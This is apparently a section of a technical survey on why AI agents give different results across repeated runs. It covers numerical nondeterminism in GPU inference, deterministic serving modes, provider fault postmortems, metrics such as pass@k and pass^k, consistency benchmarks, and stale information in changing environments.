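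These set-ups differed in hardware as well as batch size, and a customer whose requests always go to the same kind of machine might see less variation. Xin and colleagues changed only the load. They gave 1,319 school-level mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B with greedy decoding, sending 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The text of the response changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16.

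Load alone often changes the wording but rarely changes the result on easy problems. An agent that reasons for thousands of tokens before choosing an action is closer to the AIME case.

Rounding is less of a concern at nonzero temperatures. Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at temperature 0.7 and averaged many runs for each problem. With 64 runs per problem, accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by less than one point between set-ups, and for the Qwen-based reasoning model it varied more with FP32 than with BF16. Most of the variation that remained after averaging was probably sampling noise.

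### Whether thread timing matters

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan and colleagues agree with He that the order of addition causes the differences, but they disagree with him about why the order changes. A GPU runs thousands of small pieces of work, called threads, at the same time. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes to thread scheduling, where results get added in whatever order the threads happen to run. A passage from their paper is quoted by He as an example of a common explanation that he considers "not entirely wrong" but thinks misses the main cause.

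GPUs do have an operation that works as Yuan and colleagues describe, called an atomic add. It lets many cores add to the same total as soon as they finish, in no fixed order, so software that uses it can give different results on identical data. But He argues that a model normally doesn't need atomic adds to compute its next token, because either there are enough separate lists of numbers for each core to add up its own, or the software combines the subtotals in a fixed order. The main exception in language models is a step used in training, when developers work backwards through the model to adjust its weights.

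The evidence supports He's explanation. The 1,000 repeated multiplications matched even though the GPU was running many threads each time. The 1,000 answers about Feynman also matched once the routines were batch-invariant, although that change didn't make threads finish in a fixed order. The twelve set-ups don't settle the question, because changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU can change the order of addition without any difference in thread timing. Yuan and colleagues also report that outputs can still vary when developers switch on the "deterministic" option in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. On He's account, this happens because such an option makes a routine repeatable for the same batch, but the batch keeps changing.

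He claims only that the GPU routines in a typical language model are free of timing effects, not that all GPU routines are. If this is right, people who run their own server can repeat a result by sending it exactly the same set of requests again. Customers of a shared service can't do this because they don't control other customers' requests.

The two explanations also lead to different remedies. Yuan and colleagues reduce the rounding errors by using FP32, which takes twice the memory and running time of BF16. Their LayerCast method stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Higher precision only makes rounding less likely to flip a near-tie, while batch invariance prevents such flips as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same.

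### Deterministic serving and its cost

He's speed test used a server with one GPU running vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. With standard settings, the server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention routine reduced this to 42 seconds.

The developers of SGLang, another open-source serving program, soon added a deterministic mode based on He's routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes their tests, which used the model Qwen3-8B and three attention routines. In the hardest test, they cut prompts of different lengths from the same long text and sent them in random batches 50 times. One prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt produced a single output in deterministic mode. Deterministic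 mode was about 34% slower on average with the two faster attention routines, and the developers recommended it mainly for debugging and work that others need to reproduce.

SGLang's mode can also make sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero. It derives the random numbers for each request from that request's seed, so the same text and seed should always give the same tokens. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs stayed the same only when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling, and changed when another request used greedy decoding or top-p.

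On busy servers, deterministic modes slow generation by much more than 34%. Xin and colleagues tested the current versions of these modes with four GPUs and realistic traffic. Compared with normal serving, each token took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. The highest figures come from servers that received requests faster than they could handle them, so their queues kept growing.

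A single request for repeatable output can also slow down everyone else's. In tests for *LLM-42* (2026), adding one such request forced the whole batch onto the slower routines and cut the server's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification rather than to serve the public.

Researchers have since made batch-invariant inference faster. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that keeps most of the fast routines but pads each batch to a fixed size, so the software doesn't change its method. Xin and colleagues based their system, Detent, on the observation that many fast routines are already batch-invariant. Outputs vary because the software picks a different routine, or different settings for it, as the batch changes. Detent fixes those choices in advance for the expected traffic and takes only 1.04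 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving. If the traffic changes and the operator doesn't adjust the settings, Detent can become much slower. In the worst case, settings chosen for one kind of traffic took 4.17 times as long on another kind as settings tuned for that kind.

Part of the demand for this work comes from training. In reinforcement learning, one program runs the model to generate answers and another uses those answers to adjust the model's weights. If the two programs round differently, they compute different probabilities for the same tokens. In one training run that Xin and colleagues repeated, the model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with ordinary software, but reached 0.843 when the two programs computed identical numbers. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Vosti* that DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into the software it uses to train its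 V4 model.

A "deterministic" mode may not cover everything a server does. Qin and colleagues tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by comparing all the logits bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test, and SGLang's passed them all with one of two attention routines. With Gemma 3 4B, both modes failed at least part of every test. For example, vLLM's logits matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between different batches, and in none of 90 comparisons between different ways of dividing a prompt into chunks. Most of these mismatches may be too small to change a token, but any of them could change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

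In one test, Qin and colleagues had a model write a response, then gave a fresh copy of the server the same prompt and the response so far, and compared the logits for the next token. The text was the same both times, but the model had generated part of it in the first run and received all of it as input in the second. With Gemma 3 4B in SGLang's deterministic mode, the logits matched in at most 5 of 384 comparisons. Someone who investigates an agent's past run by pasting its recorded history back into the model may therefore get slightly different probabilities from those behind the original action.

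Qin and colleagues also point out that a deterministic system can still be wrong. If the Lisbon agent's near-tie happens to favour Hotel B, a batch-invariant server will choose Hotel B every time it receives the same text.

### Changes made by the provider

Outputs can also differ because the provider has changed something. The same model name may now refer to a newer version, or the request may go to different hardware. Software faults can have similar effects, and affected users often can't distinguish any of these causes from chance.

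Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. The faults overlapped in time and affected different models and platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers made the fault worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed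 nothing.

Another fault, on the TPU servers, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault involved rounding and batch size. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when greedy decoding should select it. Some steps of the calculation used 16 bits and others 32, so the token ranked most probable could differ between steps. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With some models and some batch sizes, the shortcut could pick entirely the wrong tokens. A prompt that had just worked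 could therefore fail when a user sent it again, and the bug's behaviour could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

The TPU bug was worse than ordinary rounding differences because it could remove a token that was far more probable than the others. Ordinary differences change the outcome only when two tokens are nearly tied, and in tests by Xin and colleagues they left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Anthropic says it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load. Rounding can still make replies vary with load, but a different reply isn't necessarily worse.

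Anthropic's own tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and moved some other calculations to 32 bits. It also said it would start testing quality continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

An agent's behavior can also change when its model and servers stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. One, on March 4, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it respond faster. Another, on April 16, added an instruction to keep replies short, and one test later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic reversed both of these changes. Developers who used the model directly through the API were not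 affected.

The third change caused a failure specific to agents. Anthropic meant to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug caused the software to delete it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude Code kept working, but with less and less of the record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. In the notation for the agent's loop, the policy was the same but the history $h_t$ had lost some of its contents. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle and two unrelated experiments hid it.

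Providers don't always know the cause when they first report a problem. In *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from October 27, OpenAI listed three affected parts of its API and said only that it was investigating.

The timing of odd results can help a customer tell rounding differences from a fault or an update. Rounding differences are present every day, while a fault or an update begins on a particular date and may affect only some users. To spot the pattern, an operator has to record the date, model version and settings of every run. For example, someone who compared Claude Code on March 3 and March 5, 2026, without choosing an effort level would have compared two different settings of the same model.

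## How much do repeated runs of the same task differ?

Sampling and rounding can change how an agent words a message, which tools it calls and whether it completes the task. Most studies of repeated runs measure completion, because it is the easiest to score and matters most to users.

An average success rate hides much of the variation between runs of the same task. An agent that succeeds in 50% of its runs might solve the same half of the tasks every time, or it might have a 50% chance of solving each task.

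### Scoring repeated runs

Researchers use two measures to describe success over repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50% on both measures for any $k$. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code that has reliable tests. Pass^k is more relevant to a booking agent, because each customer gets only one attempt.

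Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, estimate both for each task and then average over the tasks. If $s$ of a task's $r$ runs succeed, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{r-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{r}{k} \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{s}{k} \Big/ \binom{r}{k}$$

The symbol $\binom{r}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $r$ runs. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.64 for pass^2, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. With $k = 1$, both measures equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1.

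Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency on each task as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is again the share of successful runs, and then average the scores over all tasks. Four successes in five runs give $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and so does one success in five.

Using few runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds by coin flip has a true success rate of 0.5 and should score zero, but five flips never come out exactly even. Of the 32 possible sequences of five results, 2 have the same result throughout and score 1, 10 have a single odd result and score 0.36, and 20 score 0.04. The average is

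$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.36 + 20 \times 0.04}{32} = 0.2.$$

An agent with true success rate $p$ has an expected score of $(2p-1)^2 + 4p(1-p)/K$ when the score is computed from $K$ runs. For the coin-flipping agent this is $1/K$, or 0.33 with three runs and 0.1 with ten. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. An agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs can't score below 0.64, no matter how its successes are spread across tasks, while an agent that succeeds in 50% can score close to zero. A very weak agent will look fairly consistent because it nearly always fails.

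### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which the agent has to resolve an issue reported in an open-source project. Automated tests check whether the agent's change works. The researchers paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They ran each pair on every task ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 trajectories.

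The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
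| Devstral 2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral 2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs with identical settings were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym solved 19.8% of the tasks in one run and 25.2% in another. Setting the temperature to zero never lowered the standard deviation and raised it in four of the six pairs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance.

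A standard deviation of 1.5 points can mislead someone who compares two agents on one run each. Even if the agents are identical, their scores will differ by three points or more about one time in six. Mehta found that variation between runs can also change rankings. Over ten runs per question, four models answered 81.5%, 79.6%, 73.7% and 72.2% of 200 questions correctly. When Mehta repeatedly drew a single run per question, the resulting ranking differed from the ten-run ranking 29.3% of the time.

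Results on individual tasks vary much more than the overall score. At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run (pass@1), but it solved 52.9% at least once in five runs (pass@5) and only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The remaining 37.4%, or about 187 of the 500 tasks, had mixed results. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points because new successes on some tasks mostly cancelled new failures on others. A developer could therefore see a steady overall score and still get a different result when repeating a single task.

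The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. The measured values are much closer together because the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never others. Devstral 2 in nano-agent solved more tasks, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so it solved 27.1% of tasks in some runs but not all.

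### Where the coding runs split

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32. Runs diverged later with greedy decoding (temperature 0), but still within the first 1% of the trajectory.

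In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django's Paginator class, which splits lists into pages, handles iteration. Two greedy runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code." In the first run, the model guessed the path of the relevant file and searched only there. It later inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, studied more of the code and solved the task.

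Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite results to a small difference in wording that grew as the runs continued. The example fits that account but doesn't prove it, since the runs could have diverged further for unrelated reasons after token 94. To test the effect of the wording, someone would have to continue from each version many times and compare the success rates.

Setting the temperature to zero also cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, far more than run-to-run variation can explain. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Repetition may also have contributed, since Pipis and colleagues found that greedy decoding can make reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves, but Bjarnason and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Devstral 2 did about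 equally well at zero and at its recommended temperature, which is only 0.2.

### Fifteen models on two tests

That study covered only coding tasks and three models with downloadable weights. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One of their tests, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customers who want to change a booking or get a refund, and checks whether the agent leaves the airline's database in the correct state. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

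They planned five runs per task and concluded that outcome consistency was low for all models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project, publishes the detailed scores. Its *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists consistency scores from 0.58 to 0.84. Four agents share the top score, with accuracies of 79.2%, 73.3%, 68.5% and 12.9%. The least accurate of the 15 agents therefore ties with the most accurate, mostly because it fails so often. Its low accuracy alone guarantees a consistency score of at least 0.55.

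Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The smaller models' lower accuracy could also produce this pattern in the outcome score.

The agents tended to use a similar mix of actions in each run but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. One of their measures compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the sequences of actions by edit distance. On GAIA, every agent scored higher on the mix (0.71 to 0.90 across agents) than on the sequence (0.53 to 0.79).

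Part of this gap comes from how the scores are calculated. Suppose one run searches twice and then books, while another searches three times and then books. The order is the same, but the extra search lowers the sequence score to 0.75, while the score for the mix of actions is 0.99. Some of the apparent difference in order may therefore come from runs taking a different number of steps.

The amount of work also varied between runs of the same task. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistent use of resources, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly half the average. When Mehta ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks, the standard deviation of the number of steps was 17.7% of the average for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, even though Claude took nearly twice as many steps. The variation therefore depends on the model as well as on run length.

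### Whether newer models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability across 24 months of model releases, with moderate progress on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Their overall score averages consistency, how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success, and how well the agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and rephrased requests. Confidence estimates improved noticeably, but consistency improved little.

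Three pages of Princeton HAL's dashboard give a closer look at τ-bench: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The models were released in March 2024, December 2025 and April 2026, respectively.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Mix of actions | Sequence of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.613 |
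| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.857 | 0.754 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.815 |

Action sequences became clearly more consistent, but outcome consistency rose much less than accuracy. These figures also rest on very few results. The paper describes five runs per task, but an accuracy of 79.5% on 26 tasks fits 62 successes in 78 runs, or three per task. Five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all three have the same outcome and 0.11 otherwise. The three outcome consistency scores would then correspond to mixed results on seven tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5.

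A difference of two tasks is too small to establish a trend. The result that the runs agreed on did change, from mostly failure to mostly success. Claude 3 Haiku must have failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks in all three runs, while GPT-5.5 must have solved at least 18 of them in all three. When Sierra released τ-bench in June 2024, agents based on models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than half of the tasks, and only about 25% of attempts to solve the same task eight times in a row succeeded.

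GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on open-ended questions. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for the model lists 62.8% accuracy on GAIA, and its outcome-consistency score there is 0.60, among the lowest of the 15. That score means that one run succeeded and the other failed in 25% to 30% of pairs of runs on the same question, depending on whether the score comes from three or five runs per question.

Other tests also found large differences between runs on individual tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) covers operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working in the Claude Code scaffold, attempted 107 tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. On the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and only one every time. The researchers chose one of the runs because it was close to their main result, so the runs were not a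 purely random sample. That choice could affect the exact figures, but it is unlikely to explain why so few of the solved tasks were solved all three times.

Shorter tasks can give much steadier results. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that looks for bugs in car infotainment systems by navigating their menus. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent ran six test scenarios five times each. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps had the same outcome every time, while those with more than seven were less stable. Runs of the same scenario that reached a verdict always agreed on whether there was a bug. The variation came from runs that hit a limit on steps or retries and stopped with an error. An operator can detect these failures and rerun the test, but a wrong answer is harder to detect when the agent finishes normally.

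### Consistently wrong answers

Repeating a task exposes an error only if some of the runs avoid it. Mehta's 8,000 question-answering runs provide a measure of how often every run makes the same error. Mehta counted a model as consistent on a question if its ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and as inconsistent if they used four or more. The study rated questions as easy if the four models' average accuracy was 80% or more, hard if it was below 40%, and medium otherwise.

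On easy questions, three of the four models were more accurate when they behaved consistently. The difference was 16.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11.2 for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.8 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no difference because it answered more than 90% of easy questions correctly either way. On medium questions, all four models were more accurate when they were consistent, although these groups were small.

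The results were very different for the 36 hard questions. Of the 144 combinations of a model and a question, the model was consistent in 61, and its majority answer was marked wrong in 52 of those (85%).

That figure overstates the problem. About 30% of the 52 answers were correct but worded differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Removing them leaves about 36 wrong answers, or roughly 60% of the consistent cases. A high error rate is also expected, because Mehta defined hard questions as those the models usually got wrong. With more lenient scoring, consistent models were still 9 to 16 points more accurate than inconsistent ones on the hard questions.

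Consistent behaviour across runs is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but the runs can all make the same mistake. Across all 200 questions, the share with consistent behaviour but a wrong majority answer ranged from 5.5% for Llama to 10% for Claude, before any correction for wording. An operator who accepts an answer because the runs behaved alike would accept most of these errors too.

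Variation between runs sometimes helped. In 27 of the 69 hard cases where a model was inconsistent, at least one of its ten runs found the right answer. The operator would still need a way to recognise that answer, since most runs could be wrong.

Mehta defines consistency by the agent's actions, so "consistent" runs could still give different answers after the same searches. The success scores for coding agents and τ-bench show repeated failure but not whether the agent made the same mistake each time, so we can't tell from them how many of those failures came from one persistent wrong belief.

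### What the studies can attribute to each source

Mehta's design rules out changes in the environment, because the agents searched a fixed set of texts and no run could alter what another run found. The differences must have come from sampling or from the computation behind the model's output. In a smaller test with 20 questions and five runs at each temperature, Claude and Gemini took the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question at a temperature of zero. Llama averaged 2.3 different sequences per question at zero, 2.1 at 0.3 and 3.3 at 0.7. If the service really used greedy decoding at zero, inference nondeterminism alone was enough to make Llama's actions vary.

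A model service may not apply the temperature a researcher sets. At first, Gemini repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7, because the service did not fully apply the temperature setting until Mehta also set top-p to 0.95. GPT-5's average rose only from 1.4 sequences at temperature zero to 1.6 at 0.7. According to OpenAI's documentation, older GPT-5 models reject custom temperatures, so the GPT-5 runs at temperature zero may not have been greedy.

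The coding study at temperature zero excludes intended sampling but doesn't separate the effects of the inference engine from those of the environment. Bjarnason and colleagues name both as possible causes, and a coding agent's tools can return different results because of timing. In the Python class example, the runs split while the model was still reasoning, before its first tool call, so no tool result could have caused the split. The median first differences, at tokens 32 and 56, suggest that such early splits were common. Tool results may still have pushed the runs further apart later, and the study doesn't show how many failures they caused.

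The similar standard deviations also don't show that rounding causes as much variation as sampling. Either can make two runs diverge, after which they work from different histories. The spread in success rates then depends largely on how many tasks the agent could either solve or fail. Removing one cause may change little if another soon makes the runs diverge anyway, so a proper comparison has to vary the sources separately.

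Grading can add variation that doesn't come from the agent. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test for agents that work with images and tools, uses a language model as a judge. Success rates across three complete reruns of GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. When the researchers graded the same finished runs three times, the standard deviation was 0.95 points. For Kimi 2.6, it was 0.70 points for complete reruns and 0.79 for regrading. Three repeats give imprecise estimates, but someone who looked only at the scores could easily mistake the judge's inconsistency for the agent's.

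Repeated runs can differ slightly even at temperature zero. In *MemCode* (2026), six repeated tests of a system that answers questions about long conversations differed by at most 13 correct answers out of 1,540. The paper lists the model provider's servers and borderline decisions by the automatic judge among the possible causes.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that they could attribute differences between runs to causes other than sampling, such as rounding. This works for at most nine of the 15 models, because the other six are reasoning models without an adjustable temperature. Those six kept their providers' default settings, so sampling may explain some of their variation.

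In both tests, the environment could also vary between runs. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, so the agent may receive a differently worded reply even if it acts the same way. On GAIA, the agents browsed the live web, where pages can change or fail to load. GPT-5.5's lower consistency on GAIA could come from the harder, more open-ended questions, changes on the web or both, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

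## What happens when the environment changes during a task?

Repeated runs can also differ because the environment changed during one of them, as when another customer booked Hotel A's last refundable room in the Lisbon task. This difference is not in itself a defect, because the agent has to respond to the change.

### Where changes come from and who notices them

*DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts exogenous events, which the agent doesn't cause, by source. The user may revise the request. A resource or tool may change, as when a room sells out or a booking service goes down. Outside news, such as a typhoon warning for the destination, may also affect the task.

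They also sort events by visibility. A loud event comes with a notice to the agent. A silent event comes with none, so the agent can discover it only by using its tools to look. A partly visible event gives the agent a hint, and it has to investigate the rest. The Lisbon task could have events of every kind:

| Source | Announced | Silent | Partly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The user writes that the stay has moved to 13 March. | The user changes the date in a shared calendar and doesn't mention it. | The user writes only "my dates have changed". |
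| Rooms and tools | The booking tool returns an error because Hotel A is full. | Hotel A raises its price after the search. | Hotel A's page now carries the words "terms updated", without the new terms. |
| Outside information | The airline emails that it has cancelled the user's flight. | The airline cancels the flight, but the email goes to another address. | A news alert mentions a strike but not which flights it affects. |

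Better reasoning alone cannot solve the problem of silent events. The agent chooses its action from the history $h_t$, and a silent event changes the state $s_t$ without adding anything to that history. The agent therefore has the same probabilities for its next action whether or not the price has gone up. It can respond only if it checks the price again, either by chance or because its instructions or scaffold make it do so.

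A change can affect the goal or only the means of reaching it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a meeting planned for 15:30. If the user moves it to 16:00, the right result becomes a booking for 16:00. If the meeting room becomes unavailable, the right result is still a meeting at 15:30, and the agent has no authority to move it. Similarly, the Lisbon user's limits still apply when Hotel A's last room is gone. If every hotel under €150 sold out, the agent should report this instead of booking one for €160.

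### Passing and lasting faults

A tool that returns an error may work again a second later, or it may be down for the day. Retrying works in the first case but wastes time in the second, when the agent needs another tool or plan. Retrying can also do harm. If a payment went through but the confirmation got lost, a second attempt may charge the user twice, unless the payment service recognises repeated requests.

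A test called ToolMaze compares these situations. Some of its faults produce an error message, and others silently corrupt a tool's output. Either kind can be temporary or lasting. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed when Yang and colleagues ran the test.

| Model | No fault | Error message, passing | Error message, lasting | Corrupted output, passing | Corrupted output, lasting |
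|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 67.3% | 26.8% | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 47.0% | 33.5% | 9.3% | 11.5% |

A temporary error with a message lowered GPT-5.5's score by less than three percentage points, while a lasting one lowered it by 43. Corrupted output was more damaging still, even when the fault was temporary and a second call could have returned correct data. The agents had no error message to prompt that call. General ability also gave the models little protection, since GPT-4o, released in 2024, coped better with lasting errors than GPT-5.5.

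### A race between the model and the world

An agent that reads a price and then spends half a minute deciding acts on a price that is half a minute old. The time between the observation and the action is called the check-to-use gap. Programmers have long known this problem from ordinary software, where one program can check a file and another can replace it before the first opens it.

An agent may read a fact with one tool call and rely on it in a later call, and the fact can change in between. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that need at least two tool calls, and found that such a change could invalidate a step in 56 of them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied changes that happen within a single step. A browser agent takes a snapshot of a page, typically thinks for 5 to 15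 seconds, and then clicks on the live page, which may have changed in the meantime.

Not every change matters. Jiang and colleagues write $s_c$ for the state at the time of the check, $s_u$ for the state at the time of use, and $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ for the object or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The action goes astray if

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

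A new advertisement at the bottom of the hotel page satisfies only the first condition. A price increase from €118 to €160 beside the "Book" button satisfies both, because the same click now means paying more.

The size of the risk depends on how fast the relevant fact changes and how long the gap is. Suppose changes arrive at random at a steady average rate $\lambda$. The chance of at least one change during a gap of length $g$ is

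$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda g}.$$

If a fact changes once in ten minutes on average and the gap is 30 seconds, then $\lambda g = 0.05$ and the risk is about 5% for one action. For twenty such actions, each with its own gap, it is

$$1 - (e^{-0.05})^{20} = 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63.$$

An agent with a 95% chance of avoiding outdated facts at each step is more likely than not to act on one at least once in twenty actions. Halving the gap to 15 seconds lowers that risk to 39%.

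This calculation assumes that the agent rereads the fact before each action. If it reads the fact only once, at the start, and then acts every 30 seconds, its information is half a minute old at the first action and ten minutes old at the last. On average, the fact has then changed since the agent last read it for 7.7 of the twenty actions, compared with one if the agent rereads it each time. An agent's stored notes can remain for days or weeks after the facts they record have changed, so the delay between reading a fact and acting on it can be much longer.

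Real changes are less regular than the formula assumes. Hotel rooms sell in bursts, so a change is more likely on the evening before a holiday than on a quiet morning. The formula also gives the chance of any change, including harmless ones such as a price drop.

Random sampling can affect whether an agent books a room before a rival customer does. Yuan and colleagues found a spread of about 9,200 tokens in the length of one model's answers to the same problem, which comes to about a minute and a half at 100 tokens a second. If two runs of an agent differed this much, one could have booked the room while the other was still generating tokens, even if the rival tried to book at the same moment in both. Someone comparing the two records would see a sold-out hotel in only one and might blame the environment alone.

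### Shortening or removing the gap

The simplest remedy is to check again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that records relevant changes to a web page while the model computes its next action. Immediately before the agent clicks, the software checks the record, and if it finds any changes, it cancels the click and alerts the user. They tested the monitor on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, with ten runs each. The agent acted on outdated information at least once on every page without the monitor, and never with it.

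The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and reduced the gap from roughly ten seconds to about 0.13 seconds. For a fact that changes every ten minutes, that means a risk of 0.4% over twenty actions. The check can also raise false alarms, because many websites constantly refresh advertisements and other parts of the page, and a harmless change can stop the agent. The monitor covers only what the browser has loaded, so if Hotel A sells the room and the page doesn't refresh, the monitor records no change.

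Warning the model about changes is no substitute for checking for them, because the page can still change while the model is working out its next action. Jiang and colleagues added a reminder about page updates to the agent's instructions and saw no measurable improvement. Lilienthal and Hong had a model rewrite users' requests to discourage plans that check first and act later, but the number of plans with such a gap fell only from 55 to 53.

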